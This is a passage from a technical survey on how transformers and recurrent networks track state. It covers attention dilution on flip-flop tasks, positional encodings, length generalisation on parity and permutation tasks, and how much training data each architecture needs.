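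Mohsenvand isolated this effect with the card game SET. Three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Six attention layers learned to decide whether any two cards on a table complete a set with a card in hand. In training there were 8 cards on the table, which make 28 pairs. With 364 cards, which make about 66,000 pairs, average accuracy fell to 72.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Without further training, doubling all the scores raised accuracy to 83.1%, multiplying them by four raised it to 98.7%, and multiplying them by eight raised it to 99.7%. The layers had learned to recognise the right pairs, but averaging over so many other pairs made their effect on the output too small.

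But sharper attention helps only if the scores are in the right order. In another of Mohsenvand's tasks, picking the item with the highest priority, trained networks misjudged priorities by a few thousandths of the full range. This error made no visible difference with 16 items, but with thousands, many items have priorities that differ by less than this error.

In the flip-flop task, dilution doesn't necessarily cause an error. If ignored bits add nothing to the average, spreading weight over them only makes the output smaller, and a later normalisation step can scale it back up. Earlier writes are more harmful because their bits do contribute to the average. Suppose a stored 1 adds +1, a stored 0 adds −1, and the sign of the weighted total gives the answer. If the latest write scores 3 points more than each earlier one, it counts as much as 20 of them. With 25 earlier writes of random bits,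 as at the end of a typical training string, the earlier writes together outweigh the latest about once in 100,000 reads, so the head would look perfect. With 114, as in a typical dense string, the same head would be unreliable, giving the wrong answer about once in 40 reads.

### Finding the latest write

That example assumes the head already gives the latest write more weight than earlier ones. But all writes of the same bit look alike, so the head has to use position to tell them apart, and relying on position can conflict with skipping ignored instructions.

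Suppose a head gives each write a bonus of 100 points and subtracts 1 point from every instruction for each step back from the read. A write 10 steps back scores 90, well above the ignore instruction just before the read, but a write 120 steps back scores −20, which is below it. The head therefore fails whenever the last write is more than about 100 steps back, which is very rare in training but common in the sparse test.

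Lowering the deduction to 0.6 points per step extends the head's reach to about 166 steps, but makes neighbouring writes harder to tell apart. If the three instructions immediately before the latest write are also writes, they have 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 times its weight. These add up to 1.02, so the three can outweigh the latest write if they all store the opposite bit. This pattern comes before about 1 read in 8,000 in training and 1 in 90 in the dense test. A much larger bonus would avoid both problems, but training on ordinary strings does little to push the network towards one.

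Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, consider this conflict between content and position a main reason why transformers generalise poorly to new lengths. They trained small transformers with nine kinds of attention on the flip-flop task. All nine got every in-distribution string right. The table gives the percentage of error-free strings for six of the nine, averaged over four runs.

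| Treatment of position | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|
| No position information added | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| A learned vector for each position | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| Rotary encoding (RoPE), common in language models | 72.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer, which discounts older symbols by a learned amount | 93.4% | 100% |
| Contextual position encoding, which counts selected symbols | 95.1% | 100% |
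| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% |

The first and third rows show the conflict most clearly. The model without position information had almost no trouble with distant writes but couldn't pick the latest of many. The model with rotary encoding had the opposite problem. The first model's score of 0.15% understates its accuracy on individual reads, because a dense string has about 115 reads and a single error makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, an error rate of 5 or 6% per read would produce that score.

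Opper and colleagues' threshold relative attention avoids the conflict. It first removes every position whose content score is below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. If only the writes remain, the latest write is always the nearest, whether 2 or 200 ignored instructions follow it. The model can then use a strong recency bias without losing distant writes.

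In rotary encoding, position affects the score between two symbols only through the distance between them. *PaTH Attention* (2025) also lets the symbols in between change the score. A write can therefore cancel the scores of all earlier writes, while an ignore instruction leaves them unchanged. The latest write then no longer competes with earlier ones, however close together they are, but its score must still be far enough above those of the other symbols to avoid dilution.

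Theory also helps explain why the latest write is hard to find. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) compares ordinary attention with an idealised kind that puts all its weight on the highest score and breaks ties by taking the leftmost position. At fixed numerical precision, the two can express the same functions, and neither can find the latest write in strings of every length. The two-layer solution mentioned above doesn't contradict this, because its weights grow with the length of the string. The task is possible at a fixed length of 512, so the result doesn't make errors inevitable there.

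### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers on the flip-flop task while looking for ways to remove the errors.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data | largest reduction; no errors in 6 of 25 runs |
| Strong dropout on the embeddings (randomly removing half of the input vectors' values during training) | about 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
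| A penalty for spreading attention widely | about 10 times fewer |
| Fixed instead of learned position encodings | fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| More ordinary data or more training steps | fewer on sparse strings, but more on dense ones |
| More layers, wider layers or more attention heads | no consistent effect |

Adding rare strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin, but it made sparse and dense strings part of the training distribution, so the tests no longer measured extrapolation. This is a practical solution when the designer knows which unusual inputs to expect. Even so, 19 of the 25 runs made at least one error.

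The penalty for spreading attention made attention more selective, but sometimes the model concentrated it on the wrong write. In one small model, attention settled on an early write and stayed there after later ones, probably because every later position can attend to an early write, so early writes appear in more of the training signal. Changing the softmax temperature didn't remove the errors either. So dilution can't fully explain flip-flop errors, even though changing the scale of the scores nearly solved the SET task.

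Changing the attention formula can remove dilution directly. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but alternatives such as α-entmax can. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if k relevant positions score higher than the others by a fixed margin, α-entmax keeps a weight of about 1/k on each, however many irrelevant positions there are. With softmax at a fixed temperature, the weight on each relevant position shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. But α-entmax still needs scores that separate the latest write from earlier ones.

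Threshold relative attention combines this kind of exact removal with a better measure of distance, which may be why it succeeded on both tests. Its perfect result comes from only four runs of one small model, compared with 100 runs for the LSTM. It also solves a narrower problem than recurrence. Opper and colleagues note that it doesn't provide full state tracking, and finding the latest write isn't enough for parity or permutations, where every input can affect the answer.

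Recurrence doesn't guarantee perfect results either. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) tested Mamba-2, a recurrent model with a simpler state update than an LSTM. On the standard flip-flop task, it reached 100% accuracy in-distribution, but on out-of-distribution strings it reached 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two. This type of model can represent a solution that works at every length, but as with transformers, training may not find it exactly.

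### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

An in-distribution test contains very few of the inputs on which shortcuts fail. Liu and colleagues tested their parity networks on 2,048 strings of length 100 at a time. The chance that such a test includes any string with 75 or more ones is about 1 in 1,700, so even if a network got all such strings wrong, the test would almost never reveal it.

The flip-flop test was larger, but its 26,508 reads would on average include fewer than one whose last write was more than 100 instructions back. Such reads were also rare in the main model's training data, making up about 70 of roughly 4.2 million. Getting all of them wrong would lower training accuracy by less than 0.002 percentage points, so training does very little to correct these errors.

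A perfect test score also doesn't rule out errors on ordinary inputs. Zero errors in 26,508 reads is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1 in 9,000. Larger computations use memory units many times, and at an error rate of 1 in 9,000, a computation with 9,000 reads would go wrong at least once about 63% of the time. This is why Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% as a failure on this task.

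Liu and colleagues also looked for the same weakness in language models of the time, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The models were given a story in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, and had to give the final state of the light. Larger models did better, but all of them became less accurate as the story got longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that attention glitches are one reason language models sometimes contradict the text they are given. They did not test this, and the results on the story are not enough to show it, because a model may also fail by misunderstanding the task.

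## How accuracy falls beyond the training length

Longer inputs expose a transformer to unfamiliar position numbers, larger counts, more distant symbols and more items to spread attention over, all at once. They can also require more rounds of combining than the network has layers. Accuracy on long strings can therefore fall for several reasons, which experiments have only partly separated.

### Parity and brackets beyond 40 symbols

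Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths at every multiple of 8 up to 128. One task was to compute the parity of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The other used nested brackets of two kinds, at most four deep, and the state was the list of brackets still open. On both tasks, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 symbols, while an LSTM made no errors at any tested length.

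Later symbols can't affect earlier outputs, so the extra errors on longer strings come from position 41 onwards. The measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a parity network is perfect up to position 40 and guesses at random after that. At length 128 it scores 66% if every position counts, 50% if only the final state counts, and almost 0% if all 128 states have to be right. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) plots its permutation results under three scoring rules, but many papers report only one, so their percentages are often not comparable.

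*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) repeats the comparison at greater lengths, with 10,000 training strings of 1 to 40 symbols. On groups smaller than S5, the transformers got at most three strings in a thousand exactly right beyond the training length, while the LSTM stayed exact up to length 1,000. The LSTM's accuracy also fell on S5, from 99.9% at length 40 to 85.8% at length 1,000. The fixed-depth transformers had already failed on S5 at length 40, so their poor results on longer S5 strings don't show how well they generalise to greater lengths.

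### What positional encodings contribute

On its own, attention compares symbols by content and ignores their order, so a positional encoding adds information about each symbol's position. When an input is longer than the training sequences, every common encoding gives the network positional information it did not see in training.

| Encoding | What the network receives | What is new beyond the training length |
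|---|---|---|
| Learned | a separate trained vector for each position | vectors that training never adjusted |
| Sinusoidal | the values of sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths at that position | new combinations of values, especially from the slowest waves |
| Linear | a number proportional to the position | larger numbers |
| Rotary (RoPE) | a rotation that makes attention scores depend on distance | longer distances |
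| None | no direct information | smaller attention weights |

The network in the last row has no positional encoding, but it can still compute positions because position 5 can attend to five symbols and position 50 to fifty. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first symbol a weight of 1/5 at position 5 and 1/50 at position 50. Beyond the training length, this weight becomes smaller than it ever was in training.

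To find out how much the unseen positions mattered, Liu and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 400 to all the position numbers in each training batch. The strings still had 40 symbols, but training now covered all the positions that a 128-symbol string would use. Accuracy on longer strings improved greatly on both tasks but was still not perfect. Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect. Unseen positions therefore caused much, but not all, of the drop.

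For parity, unfamiliar counts can explain the rest of the drop in accuracy, because shifting the position numbers doesn't change how many ones a string contains. No training string could contain more than 40 ones, but at length 128 fewer than one string in 50,000 has 40 or fewer.

That explanation doesn't work for brackets, since the nesting never goes more than four deep, however long the sequence is. Precision may be part of the problem. If a head finds the depth by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, one extra level changes the average by 1/40 at position 40 but only 1/128 at position 128. The MLP would then have to separate values closer together than any in training. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they say they don't clearly understand why removing the encoding helped with brackets.

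On the nine-place gridworld, sinusoidal and linear positional encodings did about equally well at the training length, but the sinusoidal encoding was much worse at twice that length. On the task of recognising repetitions of "abab", the sinusoidal encoding had a clear advantage at the training length but lost most of it when the length doubled. So accuracy at the training length is a poor guide to which encoding will work better on longer sequences.

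Anil and colleagues, in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), found that fine-tuning larger models was not enough alone to make them generalise to longer inputs. Ruoss and colleagues, in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), drew increasing position numbers at random from a range much larger than the training length, which raised accuracy on longer inputs by an average of 12% over 15 tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues, in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), found that models with no positional encoding generalised better than models with any of the common encodings they tested.

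Newer results don't support leaving out the position encoding as a general rule. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained transformers of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 variable updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Models without an encoding got worse immediately beyond 256 updates, while those with rotary encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. These results may differ from the earlier ones because the tasks differ. Parity doesn't depend on order, so a model loses little without position information, but when a program overwrites a variable, the model has to find the latest value. Models without position information also did badly on flip-flop strings with many writes.

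The transformers failed even the easiest task in that benchmark at long lengths. In this task, every assignment to a variable repeats its initial value, so any one of them gives the answer. The failure is therefore more likely to come from difficulty finding the right item in a very long input than from a lack of layers.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training by choosing a suitable data format and positional encoding. But the results varied widely with the random initial weights and the random order of the training data.

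### What networks learn on the permutation task

Knowing which method a network has learned helps explain such differences. Li and colleagues investigated this in language models trained on permutations of three and five objects. For each task, they generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. The models had to give the state after every permutation (aligned state supervision). Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on general text. Others used larger Pythia models, GPT-2 models, and models with random initial weights.

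Li and colleagues first worked out what results four possible algorithms would produce on two tests. In the first test, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the state from a network's hidden vectors at a given layer. They trained a second probe to predict only the state's parity, which is whether reaching that state takes an odd or even number of swaps.

The second test, activation patching, shows where the network holds the information it uses. Li and colleagues took two sequences that differed only in their first permutation, so their final states differed. They ran the network on the second sequence, but at one layer they replaced the hidden vectors from the start up to some position with those from the first sequence. If the output changed to the first sequence's answer, the replaced vectors still held information that the final position would need. Otherwise,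 that information had already moved to later positions.

| Algorithm | What probes should find | Stretch that must be overwritten to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | each layer makes one more state readable | grows by one position per layer |
| Fully parallel | all states become readable after the same few layers | short in the first few layers; after that, no earlier stretch is enough |
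| Associative scan | the number of readable states doubles with each layer | doubles in length with each layer |
| Parity first, then a scan | parity becomes readable everywhere in early layers, the full state as in a scan | as in a scan, but once the network has computed parity, a partial stretch restores only part of the answer |

With both three and five objects, some trained models matched the associative scan and the rest matched the parity-first variant. None showed step-by-step simulation, and none matched the fully parallel algorithm, although a constant-depth solution exists for three objects. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up matching different algorithms.

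Attention patterns supported this division. Parity-first models had heads in their early layers that attended mainly to odd permutations, which is necessary for counting them. In three-object models, the strongest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in a scan model did so at more than about 3%. Attention in the scan models formed a rough tree, with later layers connecting positions that were further apart.

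In the parity-first models on three objects, the hidden vectors for the six states also formed a triangular prism, with the even states at the corners of one triangle and the odd states at the corners of the other. The pairing of even states with odd states across the two triangles differed from one run to the next, so the networks had learned different ways of splitting the same group.

Li and colleagues point out that these matches are necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. A network could double the number of readable states with each layer and still combine permutations by a rule that works only on familiar inputs. This matters for length generalisation because a correct scan and an imperfect imitation can look the same up to length 100.

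### Equal accuracy in training, different accuracy beyond it

Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff length as the length at which accuracy drops below 98%. The cutoff for the full state was close to 100, the length of the training sequences. In the scan models, parity had the same cutoff as the state. In the parity-first models, the parity cutoff was "much longer" than the state cutoff, so on somewhat longer sequences these models could still reliably predict whether the order was odd or even, but not the order itself.

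The scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first models, which seem to have trouble determining the rest of the state after finding parity. For three objects, parity reduces six possible states to three, and the network must then combine the information that identifies the correct one. Li and colleagues call the mechanism for this step brittle and suspect that it may rely on heuristics or memorised cases.

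Good accuracy at one length can hide this weakness. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of permutations of three objects, using only the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then the first 25, 50 and 100. All five models were perfect at length 25. When training moved on to 50, the two models that had learned a scan generalised to the new length, but the three parity-first models did not.

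*Recurrent Looped Transformer* reports a similar result for parity, where models with different arrangements of layers all had perfect accuracy at the training length but differed in how well they generalised to longer strings. In the permutation study, the scan models also tended to converge faster and reach a lower final loss, so the training curves gave some warning of poor length generalisation, though test accuracy near 100% did not.

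Researchers partly understand why a model learns the scan or the parity-first variant. Model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the scan when they started from pretrained weights and the parity-first variant when they started from random ones.

Li and colleagues could also change which solution a model learned by adding an intermediate task. Training a model to predict parity before the full state pushed it towards the parity-first variant, even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the scan. Training randomly initialised models to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to appear together always led to the scan. The same training on documents of random permutations had no effect, so the effect came from the documents'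 statistical structure rather than the extra training. Lengthening the sequences in stages also had no obvious effect.

It is unclear why structured documents help, but the experiment shows that a network's tendency to generalise to longer inputs can depend on something it learned before it was given the task.

### The longest sequence a scan can cover

Even a perfect scan works only up to a maximum length if the number of layers is fixed. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2^l inputs. A network with L layers can therefore combine at most 2^L inputs, and earlier inputs have no effect on the answer.

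| Layers | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence a scan covers | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 65,536 | about 1 million |

Accuracy on permutation tasks falls abruptly at this limit. With seven layers, the model computes the correct state at position 128, but at position 129 it leaves out the first input. If all 120 permutations of five objects are equally likely, omitting one input gives the right state only once in 120 cases, which is no better than guessing. On a flip-flop task, the same omission would usually not affect the result, because the latest write is rarely that far back.

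A layer with more attention heads could combine k stretches at once instead of two, which would raise the length limit to k^L, but the MLP would then have more combinations to handle. For five objects, any transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width has some length limit unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Three objects don't require a limit, because two counters in a cascade can handle any length if they count correctly. The models that Li and colleagues trained on three objects still used scans, so they had a length limit that the task doesn't require.

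This limit can't explain why accuracy fell so soon after length 100, however, because Pythia-160M has 12 layers, enough for a scan of 4,096 inputs. More likely, the network wasn't trained to perform the later rounds. The seventh round of a scan uses information from 64 places back, and the eighth uses information from 128 places back. No sequence of length 100 has a position that far back, so training doesn't teach the network the eighth round. The layer that could perform it has learned to do something else or to pass its input on.

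A recurrent network avoids this problem by using the same update at every step. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly and can add rounds as the input grows. On sequences of 256 swaps of five objects, the recurrent model in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* found the right final state 97.3% of the time, compared with 0.85% for an ordinary transformer, about the same as guessing.

The same arithmetic suggests that depth is rarely the limiting factor in large language models. At one layer per round, the 61 layers of DeepSeek's V4-Pro could scan about 2 × 10^18 inputs, far more than its context of a million tokens. The layers are also needed for other computations, and each round may take several layers, but even at three layers per round the model could scan a million inputs.

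### Pretrained language models

Pretraining on large amounts of text could lead a model to better solutions than training on permutations alone. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference it makes. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Like Liu and colleagues, they shifted positions randomly so that training covered every position in the test. They counted only runs in which the training loss reached zero.

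In one task, the model reads a string and then a query symbol, and has to give the symbol next to the query's first occurrence in the string. A second task, which is essentially the flip-flop task, uses the last occurrence instead. At the longer lengths, the fine-tuned model stayed perfect on the first-occurrence task but lost accuracy on the last-occurrence task. It also copied longer strings perfectly if every symbol was different, but made errors if symbols could repeat. Pretraining had not removed the difficulty of finding the latest match among several.

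Veitsman and colleagues found traces of the same weakness in larger models without fine-tuning. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to copy randomised Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Nearly all the errors began at a word that was followed by different words in different parts of the paragraph. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly. The meaning of ordinary text may help a model keep its place while copying, which would hide the weakness most of the time.

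Pretraining helps in some cases. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model. The later the checkpoint, the better the fine-tuned model handled inputs longer than those in its fine-tuning data. This agrees with the Pythia results, in which pretrained models tended to learn the solution that extends further. But using a larger model or more data does not reliably solve the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that the usual scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, fail to predict length generalisation.

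Pretrained models may also solve everyday tracking problems in quite different ways. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B without training them on the task. Each text described the contents of seven boxes, then described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with a question about what one box contained.

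CodeLlama seems to gather the information it needs about one box when it reaches the question, rather than tracking all the boxes as it reads. If it tracked them all, a probe at the end of the text should have been able to identify where every object was, but the probe was right less than 30% of the time, counting only objects mentioned in the text. A probe for whether an object was in the box in question was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model also seems to gather this information in parallel, because earlier states of the box did not become readable in earlier layers, which would happen in a step-by-step solution.

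Tang and colleagues suggest that the names explain the difference from the permutation study. "Remove the jar from Box 2" mentions both the object and the box, so a model can look up the relevant sentences. In a permutation task, no single input names the object that ends up in third place.

This lookup has a fault that the original test doesn't reveal. When the text removes an object, CodeLlama attaches a "removed" mark to the object itself rather than to the object in that particular box. The mark then makes the model less likely to name the object in any box. The original test contained only one object of each kind, so the mark almost always gave the right answer. It works like a spurious shortcut, because it depends on a regularity of the test rather than on the rules of the boxes. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text in which it should fail:

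| Situation | Wrongly suppressed the object: CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The larger model did better in all three and nearly solved the last one. CodeLlama relied on a crude signal tied to the object, although it also had a more precise one tied to the box. Length mattered here too, because the precise signal became harder to read as the number of operations grew, while the crude one stayed fairly stable.

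### Current models and what the small experiments predict

The state-tracking benchmark also tested pretrained models on longer sequences, in six text formats. Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a version of it with recurrent layers did well when variables never changed. When the text overwrote variables, their accuracy reached only about 90%, fell somewhat within the 8,000-token length used in most of their training, and dropped noticeably beyond it. When variables swapped values, both models performed at chance even on short inputs, so their failure on longer ones was not caused by length. Models were also much less accurate when the same updates were written as changes to named spreadsheet cells than when they were written in a format common in long-context tests.

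The strongest models in the test were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All four were good at tracking variables that never changed or that the text overwrote with new values. On tasks that computed a new value from the old one or swapped variables, their accuracy fell as the input got longer and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

This resembles the results for small transformers, but the cause may be different. These models can write out intermediate steps, so they aren't limited to one pass through a fixed number of layers. The lengths of their training examples aren't public, and inputs of 64,000 tokens may well be within the range. But texts of that length in which thousands of updates all affect the answer were probably rare in training. For these models, "longer than in training" may mean a longer chain of dependent updates rather than a longer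 text.

Real tasks contain such chains. The benchmark paper counted the steps in CruxEval, a set of short Python programs, at which changing a variable could change the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, but many others had a high share, as the harder tracking tasks do. A model can often answer questions about programs with few such steps by looking up a recent value, but for those with a high share it has to follow nearly every update.

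The small experiments are therefore a better guide to which kinds of task will trouble larger models than to the length at which the trouble will start. Small flip-flop models had difficulty with the latest of several matches, and so did a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the cutoffs near 100 permutations give little indication of where a current model will fail. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use a scan to follow situations described in ordinary language, and the results with boxes suggest that they often don't when the text names its objects. Veitsman and colleagues also question whether length generalisation will matter much for models whose training already covers very long inputs. The answer depends partly on how much more data it takes to cover many lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers need significantly more examples to learn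 several lengths together than to learn one.

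## How much training data transformers and recurrent networks need

To find out how much data each kind of network needs, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on smaller and smaller training sets until the networks no longer learned the task. They report running over 200,000 experiments in total in their summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They focused mainly on in-distribution accuracy.

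### The tasks and the search

The main task was addition modulo m, where m is also the number of states and ranged from 2 (parity) to 100. A smaller set of experiments used permutations of five objects. The maximum length was 5, 10, 20 or 30, and each task came in all three supervision formats (outcome, chain-of-thought and aligned).

Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied how they chose the string lengths. In the fixed setting, every string has the maximum length. In the mixed setting, each length from 2 to the maximum is equally likely. In the short-to-long setting, they add all the available strings of length 2 to the training set, then all those of length 3, and so on until it is full.

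They compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks, a one-layer LSTM and a dense state-space model. The state-space model multiplies its hidden state at each step by a matrix A that depends on the input:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1}.

This form suits the tasks unusually well. A matrix can add a number modulo m by rotating a vector through a fixed angle, and it can reorder objects by reordering the entries of a vector. The transformer had enough depth, since six layers can perform an associative scan of 64 inputs.

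For each combination of task, format and network, Ebrahimi and colleagues began the search for N* with the largest possible training set. This was 16 million strings, or every possible string if there were fewer, minus those kept for testing. If the network learned the task, they cut the set to a thousandth of its size. They then tried sizes between the largest set that had failed and the smallest that had worked, for up to 20 rounds. At each size, they trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three learning rates. The size counted as sufficient if at least one network reached a loss below 0.0001 on the test strings.

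Every run was limited to 250,000 training steps with 64 strings per step. A network with 1,000 training strings therefore sees each one about 16,000 times, while a network with 16 million sees each one once. N* depends on both whether the examples determine the right rule and whether training finds it within the step limit. More steps might still have helped a network that failed with the largest set.

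The search was also noisy, so trends over many results are more reliable than any single one. For example, with chain-of-thought supervision and mixed lengths up to 10, the LSTM needed 544,400 examples at modulus 10 but only 67,000 at modulus 15, which should be harder.

### Parity

The table gives N* for parity with mixed lengths. A dash means that the network failed even with the largest training set.

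| Network and supervision | Lengths up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, outcome | 37 | 549 | – | – |
| Transformer, chain-of-thought | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
| Transformer, aligned | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, outcome | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM, chain-of-thought | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
| LSTM, aligned | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The column for length 5 is of little use for comparison, because only 60 bit strings have between 2 and 5 bits. At greater lengths, the transformer needs far more strings than the LSTM. With aligned supervision, tripling the maximum length from 10 to 30 multiplies the number of strings the transformer needs by 37, while the LSTM never needs more than four. Two strings can be enough for the LSTM because at a maximum length of 30 they contain about 32 updates on average, and parity has only four combinations of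 state and input to learn.

The transformer generalises to new strings rather than memorising its training set, since 11,700 is a tiny share of the roughly two billion strings of up to 30 bits. But it needs far more training strings than the LSTM to do so.

With outcome supervision, the transformer failed at lengths up to 20 even when it could train on almost all of the about 2.1 million strings of 2 to 20 bits. The test used only 2,000 of them. More data could hardly have helped, so the obstacle must have been the training process. The LSTM learned the same task from 64 strings.

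### Each network with its best supervision

Transformers needed the least training data with chain-of-thought supervision. At modulus 5 and mixed lengths up to 20, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples with chain-of-thought supervision and 2 million with aligned supervision, probably because only chain-of-thought lets the model read back its earlier states.

Results for smaller transformers are consistent with this explanation. For parity at lengths up to 30, going from six layers to two raised the number of training examples needed only from 1,000 to 1,100 with chain-of-thought supervision, but from 11,700 to 363,800 with aligned supervision.

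The recurrent networks generally did best with aligned supervision. Comparing each network in its best format is fairer, and the result then depends on the number of states and on whether the sequence lengths vary. The next table uses a maximum length of 30.

| Modulus | Lengths | Transformer, chain-of-thought | LSTM, aligned | Dense state-space model, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fixed | 20 | 2 | 1 |
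| 5 | fixed | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| 20 | fixed | 135 | 798 | 78 |
| 50 | fixed | 470 | 7,400 | 874 |
| 100 | fixed | 1,600 | 23,700 | 3,000 |
| 2 | mixed | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | mixed | 1,700 | 47 | 10 |
| 20 | mixed | 7,400 | 820 | 116 |
| 50 | mixed | 11,200 | 6,900 | 1,600 |
| 100 | mixed | 19,100 | 28,500 | 6,000 |

Transformers sometimes learn state tracking from fewer examples than recurrent networks. At a single fixed sequence length, the transformer needs fewer examples than the LSTM when the modulus is 20 or more, and fewer than either recurrent network at moduli 50 and 100.

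At modulus 100, the transformer seems to have learned something general about addition. There are 10,000 combinations of state and input, and 1,600 strings of 30 numbers contain 48,000 updates, an average of fewer than five per combination. By chance, about 1% of the combinations would never appear. A network that learned the addition table one entry at a time would get those combinations wrong and miss the loss threshold. The transformer must have used some regularity, such as the fact that 37 + 58 equals 58 + 37.

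The test favoured chain-of-thought supervision by giving the network the correct earlier states at each step, so a mistake at one step could not affect later ones. In practice, the network has to use the states it generated itself.

Training on sequences of mixed lengths removes most of the transformer's advantage. At modulus 5, the number of examples the transformer needs rises from 34 to 1,700, while the number the LSTM needs rises only from 31 to 47.

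### The sharing factor

To find out whether learning one length helps with another, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N*_2 + N*_3 + … + N*_L) / N*_joint.

N*_n is the number of examples a network needs to learn length n alone, and N*_joint is the number a single network needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L.

Suppose separate networks need 40, 60 and 100 examples to learn lengths 2, 3 and 4, or 200 in total. If one network can learn all three lengths from 50 examples, κ is 4, and examples of one length have helped with the others. If it needs 200, κ is 1, and using one network saves no data. If it needs 500, κ is 0.4, and training three separate networks would take less data.

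These are the measured values for lengths up to 10:

| Task and network | Outcome | Chain-of-thought | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 5, transformer | 0.82 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| Modulus 5, LSTM | 21.09 | 1.03 | 4.10 |
| Modulus 5, dense state-space model | 35.13 | 1.11 | 9.83 |
| Permutations, transformer | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Permutations, LSTM | 298.38 | 0.96 | 4.55 |
| Permutations, dense state-space model | 42.97 | 0.83 | 8.76 |

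The transformer never learned length 10 in the outcome format, so its outcome value at modulus 5 must come from shorter lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similar patterns in transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, which use rotary position encoding.

The permutation values should be read with caution. Judging by the totals in the plots, the dense state-space model learned all lengths up to 10 from about 20 strings, which contain roughly 120 permutations in total, counting repeats. Five objects have 120 permutations, so if all of them could occur as inputs, many would have been missing from the training set. The experiment probably used only some of them, or a smaller group.

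The recurrent networks have their highest κ values with outcome supervision, partly because long strings are hard to learn from on their own. At modulus 5, the LSTM needed 5,900 examples to learn length 10 alone but 707 to learn every length from 2 to 10. The network can easily learn what a single update does from two numbers and their sum, then apply the same update to longer strings. If it sees only strings of ten numbers with one final answer, it has to learn all ten updates at once. A high κ therefore reflects both how much short examples help training and how much the lengths have in common.

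### Why mixed lengths cost transformers so much

With chain-of-thought supervision, the transformer's sharing factor at modulus 5 was only 0.28. It needed about 30 examples to learn each length separately, or roughly 300 for all nine, but about 1,100 to learn them together. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity.

The layout of the text suggests a simpler reason. The model reads the numbers and an equals sign before it writes the states. The number it needs for each new state is always five places back when the string has five numbers, such as 2 1 0 3 4, and ten places back when it has ten.

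At a fixed length, the network only has to learn to look back by one distance, but with mixed lengths it first has to determine the input's length and then look back by that amount. The arithmetic is the same at every length, but the network has to learn to find the next number separately for each one. At modulus 5 the arithmetic is so easy that most of the training data is probably needed for learning to find the number.

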